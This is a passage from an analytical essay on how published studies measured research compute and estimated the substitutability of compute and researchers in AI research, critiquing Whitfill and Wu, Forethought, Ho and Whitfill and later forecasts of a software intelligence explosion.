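final θ ÷ initial θ = (final w/r ÷ initial w/r)^(1 − measured σ)

For a measured σ of 1.2 and a tenfold rise in the relative price, the break-even ratio is 0.63, so the true σ is below 1 if the experiment share fell by more than 37% over the period. Based on the figures above, OpenAI's share may have fallen by more than that in one year.

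## How published studies of compute bottlenecks measured research compute

The most direct published estimates of σ for AI research come from Whitfill and Wu. They regressed compute per researcher on relative prices for four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used to train released models.

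### How Whitfill and Wu built their data

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by company and year | A year without a major release had the same training compute as the year before |
| Experiment compute | One third of training compute | The ratio was the same at every company in every year |
| Researchers | PitchBook headcounts of all staff | Researchers were a constant share of staff |
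| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Where only salaries were available, they were 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | GPU rental prices, adjusted for each chip's speed | Each company used the chips that seemed likely for that year |

The listed years give 25 observations, although the main regressions use 27.

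The one-third ratio divides $1 billion for research compute by $3 billion for training, the same press figures for OpenAI in 2024 that Epoch AI used. The ratio is too low as a measure of experiments because the $1 billion was only one year's share of the cost and the $3 billion probably included many experiments.

Whitfill and Wu then applied the ratio to the compute in released models, a much smaller quantity than OpenAI's $3 billion. The final runs for those models cost OpenAI about $0.5 billion in 2024, so a ratio of one third implies about $170 million of experiment compute. The residual method gives $4.5 billion, or 27 times as much. In FLOP, the difference may be closer to 13-fold if experiments use chips half as efficiently as final runs.

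If the estimates of experiment compute were off by the same factor every year, σ would still be correct. But the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute may well have changed over a decade in which the largest runs grew about a million-fold. Whitfill and Wu call the fixed ratio a significant limitation and say experiment compute is their coarsest variable.

The studies built their compute figures from released models rather than company totals, so customer serving does not distort them. Customer serving does affect the headcounts, which include product and operations staff.

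### Frontier-sized experiments

Whitfill and Wu estimated two models of research. In the baseline model, research depends on the number of researchers and the total amount of experiment compute, so a thousand small trials count the same as one large trial that uses the same total compute.

The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, since a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. The input is then the number of frontier-sized experiments, K/F, where K is experiment compute and F is the compute used in a final run. A lab with three times as much experiment compute as a final run uses can do three such experiments. If a unit of compute costs r, each experiment costs r × F.

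A lab that spends its budget well follows the same rule as before, with K/F in place of K and rF in place of r:

ln((K/F)/L) = constant + σ ln(w/(rF))

Chips have become cheaper per operation, so the old relative price, w/r, has risen. But final runs have grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment costs more each year relative to a researcher's wage, and w/(rF) falls.

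In the model, researchers can also learn from smaller trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the lab can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. As long as that fraction stays the same, only the constant changes. If researchers have learned to extrapolate from ever smaller trials, the number of useful experiments has grown in a way the regression doesn't capture.

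For the estimate, Whitfill and Wu moved F to the right-hand side:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln F

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
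| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors come from simulations that add random noise to the data, except in the last row, which uses conventional standard errors clustered by company. The clustered errors for the main estimates are smaller, at 0.34 and 0.18, but they are unreliable because the data cover only four companies.

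By the main estimates, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of compute in the first model but can hardly do so in the second. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is well within the margin of error of zero, although the model does not allow negative values. In Whitfill and Wu's model, runaway progress is possible with σ below 1 only if progress would speed up even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

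Only the second model's results are qualitatively similar in every test, though Whitfill and Wu describe all the results that way. In the baseline model, calculating compute prices another way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to rule out a value above 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. The evidence that compute and researchers are good substitutes is therefore fragile, even if the data on experiment compute are accurate.

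The last row addresses the concern that something else, such as rising productivity, may have pushed up both wages and compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the relative price that local wages for skilled workers could predict. A trend in the ratio of experiments to final runs can still bias this estimate, because local wages may also have had a trend over the same years.

### Training compute on both sides of the equation

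The second estimate contains no information about experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu set K to F/3, so K/F is one third at every company in every year. Putting F/3 into their equation and subtracting ln F from both sides gives:

−ln L = constant + σ ln(w/r) − σ ln F

The estimate therefore depends only on how headcounts changed as prices and final runs changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is weak support for the model because training compute appears on both sides of the regression.

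The same problem undermines their test of which model is right. They reason that if the baseline model were correct, adding training compute to the regression would leave σ unchanged. The test would be reasonable with independent data on experiments, but their figure for experiment compute is just training compute divided by three, so adding training compute would probably change σ even if the baseline model were correct.

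### Counting serving as research

Repeating the study with total compute would bias the estimate of σ in opposite directions in the two models. In the baseline model, a falling experiment share θ makes the estimate too high, as the previous section showed. In the second model, a falling θ makes it too low because the relative price falls over time.

Suppose w/(rF) falls a hundredfold and the true σ is 0.2. The number of frontier-sized experiments per researcher then falls to about 40% of its starting value, because 100^(−0.2) is about 0.4. If θ halves over the same period, total compute per researcher, measured in frontier-sized runs, falls only to about 80% of its starting value. The measured σ is then about 0.05. This makes the lab appear to need an almost fixed number of experiments per researcher, because a growing share of the compute counted as experiments is used to serve customers.

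Counting serving as research therefore moves the two estimates further apart, but this is certain only if the analyst uses w/(rF) as a single variable. Whitfill and Wu enter w/r and F separately, so part of any error would go into the coefficient on F. If θ fell exactly in step with the growth of final runs, all of the error would go into that coefficient, and the estimate of σ would be correct.

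### Could the wrong category explain the gap?

A hypothetical lab shows how large the errors would have to be. Over ten years, its relative price w/r rises 100-fold, its headcount tenfold, and the compute in its final runs 1.4 million-fold, which reproduces the baseline estimate of 2.58. That growth in final-run compute is realistic, because the trend Cunningham and colleagues cite, fourfold to fivefold a year, compounds to between 1 million-fold and 10 million-fold over a decade.

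If experiment compute grows in step with final runs, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, compute per researcher rises about 140,000-fold and the baseline model gives a σ of 2.58. The second model gives a σ of 0.24 for the same history, so the two models disagree even if every number is correct. The second estimate is lower because w/(rF) falls about 14,000-fold while frontier-sized experiments per researcher fall only tenfold.

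The next table changes one thing, the true growth of experiment compute relative to final runs:

| Ratio of experiments to final runs | σ with total compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 3.08 | 0.00 |
| Stays the same | 2.58 | 0.24 |
| Falls tenfold | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| Falls 1,400-fold | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two estimates of σ can be equal only if both are 1. OpenAI's experiments cost roughly nine times as much as its final runs in 2024. A 1,400-fold fall to that ratio would mean that experiments cost about 13,000 times as much as final runs at the start of the period. Errors in the ratio could easily change either σ by a few tenths, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

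Better data on staff would probably widen the gap between the two estimates. If the research share of the lab's headcount halved, the number of researchers rose only fivefold, and the estimates become 2.73 and 0.17.

Improvements in algorithms could narrow the gap between the two estimates more than a moderate error in the ratio would. The baseline model counts raw operations, so it leaves out Forethought's point that better methods let the same chips run more experiments. If the amount each operation achieved tripled every year, the effective price of compute would have fallen much faster than chip prices, and the hypothetical lab's baseline σ would drop from 2.58 to 1.47. The second estimate would not change, because better algorithms also make final runs more powerful, so a frontier-sized experiment would still take the same number of operations.

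Most of the gap comes from the disagreement about which experiments are useful. Forethought points out that algorithmic progress did not slow as frontier-sized experiments became scarcer, which is evidence against the second model. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that support it, in which Gundlach and colleagues find that better pretraining methods save 1.5 times as much compute each year at small scale, but 2.5 times as much at the frontier. Researchers could miss an improvement in small trials if most of its benefit appears only in large models.

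They might still find it by running trials at several small sizes and extrapolating. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, considers the related question of whether the most important advances need the most compute to discover. Neither model fits well if only some advances need that much compute.

### Forethought's ceiling on research speed

Epoch AI argued that if σ in AI research is about 0.7, as in US manufacturing, a shortage of compute would stop a software-driven acceleration before it improved efficiency tenfold. Forethought reconstructed the argument by calculating how fast research could go with unlimited labour and a fixed stock of chips. With σ at 0.7, research could go about six times as fast as it does today.

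Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research:

- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a cheaper input. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
- Manufacturing studies typically observe a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. Automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.
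- Those studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.
- Labs could choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, such as improving the software around an existing model.

Forethought also estimates σ from the maximum speed it considers plausible. It finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, given how much AI researchers could gain by designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. It therefore puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. A sceptic could instead accept a low maximum speed, a reply that Forethought says deserves more attention.

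Forethought did not measure experiment compute. It gave compute and labour equal weight, and called the weight less important than how well one replaces the other. But the weight changes the ceiling a great deal. For a lab that divides its budget well, the weight of compute equals its share of research spending at the start, s, and the ceiling is:

maximum speed = s^(σ/(σ − 1))

| σ | Compute 50% of spending | 70% | 79% |
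|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 35 times | 11 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 5.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |

The first column uses Forethought's equal weights. The other two use MiniMax's shares from the previous section, 70% for experiments alone and 79% for all its compute. At a σ of 0.83, moving from equal weights to 70% cuts the maximum speed from 32 times to about six. Moving to 79%, which counts serving and final runs as research, nearly halves it again.

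These shares do not refute Forethought's position. If a ceiling below 30 is implausible, a compute share of 70% implies that σ is above about 0.9. The dispute is then about whether researchers' intuitions about the maximum speed are better evidence than estimates of σ from other industries.

Forethought puts the chance of a very large acceleration despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining this as software progress equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden later studied a similar scenario, in which AI labour grows but experiment compute stays fixed. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Because they held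 experiment compute fixed, they did not have to forecast how a lab will divide its chips, but their result still depends on how much compute contributes to research progress.

### Growth rates from company totals

Ho and Whitfill took a different approach in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated the returns to research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Returns above 1 would let progress feed on itself if AI labour were the only input. They used data from the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

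| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 3.0-fold | Estimates for language models |
| Compute | 3.7-fold | OpenAI's total compute spending |
| Labour | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's total staff |

Compute had two thirds of the weight in the combined inputs. The logarithm of efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and that of the combined inputs by 1.15, so the returns, which are the ratio of the two, were about 0.96.

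With chips fixed, extra AI researchers would increase only labour, which makes up a third of the inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divided the returns by three to get 0.32. This assumes that σ is 1.

The compute figure includes customer serving. If the experiment share fell by a quarter each year, as R&D's share of OpenAI's compute did between 2024 and 2025, experiment compute would have grown about 2.8-fold a year. The first result for returns would then rise above the threshold of 1, to 1.15, but dividing it by three would still give only 0.38. Falling chip prices cause an error in the opposite direction, because spending grows more slowly than the amount of computing it buys.

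The two-thirds weight also depends on the estimate of research compute. Ho and Whitfill averaged two estimates of compute's share. The first, 59%, used OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. The second, 75%, included share-based pay and more kinds of R&D, and counted only research staff. Using $4.5 billion for experiments instead of $1 billion, with the same $700 million of salaries, would raise compute's share to 87%, and the returns would have to be divided by more than seven. This overstates the correction because it leaves out share-based pay, but a larger compute figure still strengthens their conclusion that compute prevents runaway progress.

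Company figures also omit outside research that labs use. Ho and Whitfill think academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than the labs' own. Including these academic inputs would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

### What later studies assumed

Whitfill and Wu later worked with Cunningham and others on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 results inconclusive. The paper avoids estimating σ by calculating how much an improvement in AI would have to raise research effort for progress to keep accelerating on its own. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The threshold is 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index, and the paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is at most 9%.

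The threshold depends on how fast experiment compute has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assumed it grew threefold a year, based on an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. That estimate is weak evidence of how labs divide their chips. If experiment compute only doubled each year and made up 70% of research spending, the threshold would fall to 11% by the same calculation. If it grew fivefold, the threshold would rise to 20%. Both are still above 9%, but 11% is above it by only two percentage points.

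Other models also replace the missing data with an assumption:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment and training compute grow at similar rates. It calculates that halving compute growth would halve growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If the number of researchers kept growing as before, the reduction would be about 45%.
- *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a lab's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In its main scenario they get 45%, 50% and 5%. There is no separate category for final training runs, so a lab that trained a larger model would seem to be doing more research.
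- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute, so its conditions for an acceleration don't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent one.

### Evidence that does not need budget data

Experiments on researchers could measure the value of compute without anyone having to classify a company's spending. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted data from such trials at AI companies, and noted that the trials would be expensive.

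*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the closest substitute so far, tests how much compute good judgement can save. AI models and human experts were given eight research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist harmful prompts. The model or expert designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent, kept the same throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

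The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

This supports Forethought's argument that having smarter researchers is different from having more researchers. Judgement that makes each experiment 2.3 times as productive is like having 2.3 times as many chips, so it raises the maximum speed of research. The saving is in time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a larger cluster would not have the same effect, because it lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't give them more rounds of learning from the results.

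The tasks also have quick feedback and fit on one chip, so they can't show whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. They don't give a value for σ either, because every attempt had one researcher and the same budget.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated runs by AI coding agents. With the agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. The agents chose how much to use, and some may have continued because their search was going well, so the result does not show that a larger budget causes better research.

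AI researchers' opinions on compute bottlenecks are mixed. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers estimated that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster despite limited compute, and stressed how uncertain they were. In an earlier survey, *Resource Democratization*, more than 500 AI researchers were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, but most of them did not face the choices of a leading lab. Neither source measured what happened when compute changed.

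Cunningham and colleagues suggest two designs that would be cheaper than a full trial. One is to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A doubling may be too small a change to settle the dispute. If compute starts at 70% of research spending, increasing the number of researchers while keeping compute fixed would have these effects on research effort:

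| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% more | 1.6 times as much |
| 1.0 | 23% more | 2.0 times as much |
| 2.58 | 27% more | 2.9 times as much |

Few managers could reliably tell a 21% gain from a 27% gain. A tenfold change would make the possibilities much easier to tell apart. AI agents make such a change easier to arrange, because a lab can start nine more copies of an agent without hiring anyone. The extra copies would need chips, so the trial would have to count their compute separately from the fixed budget for experiments.
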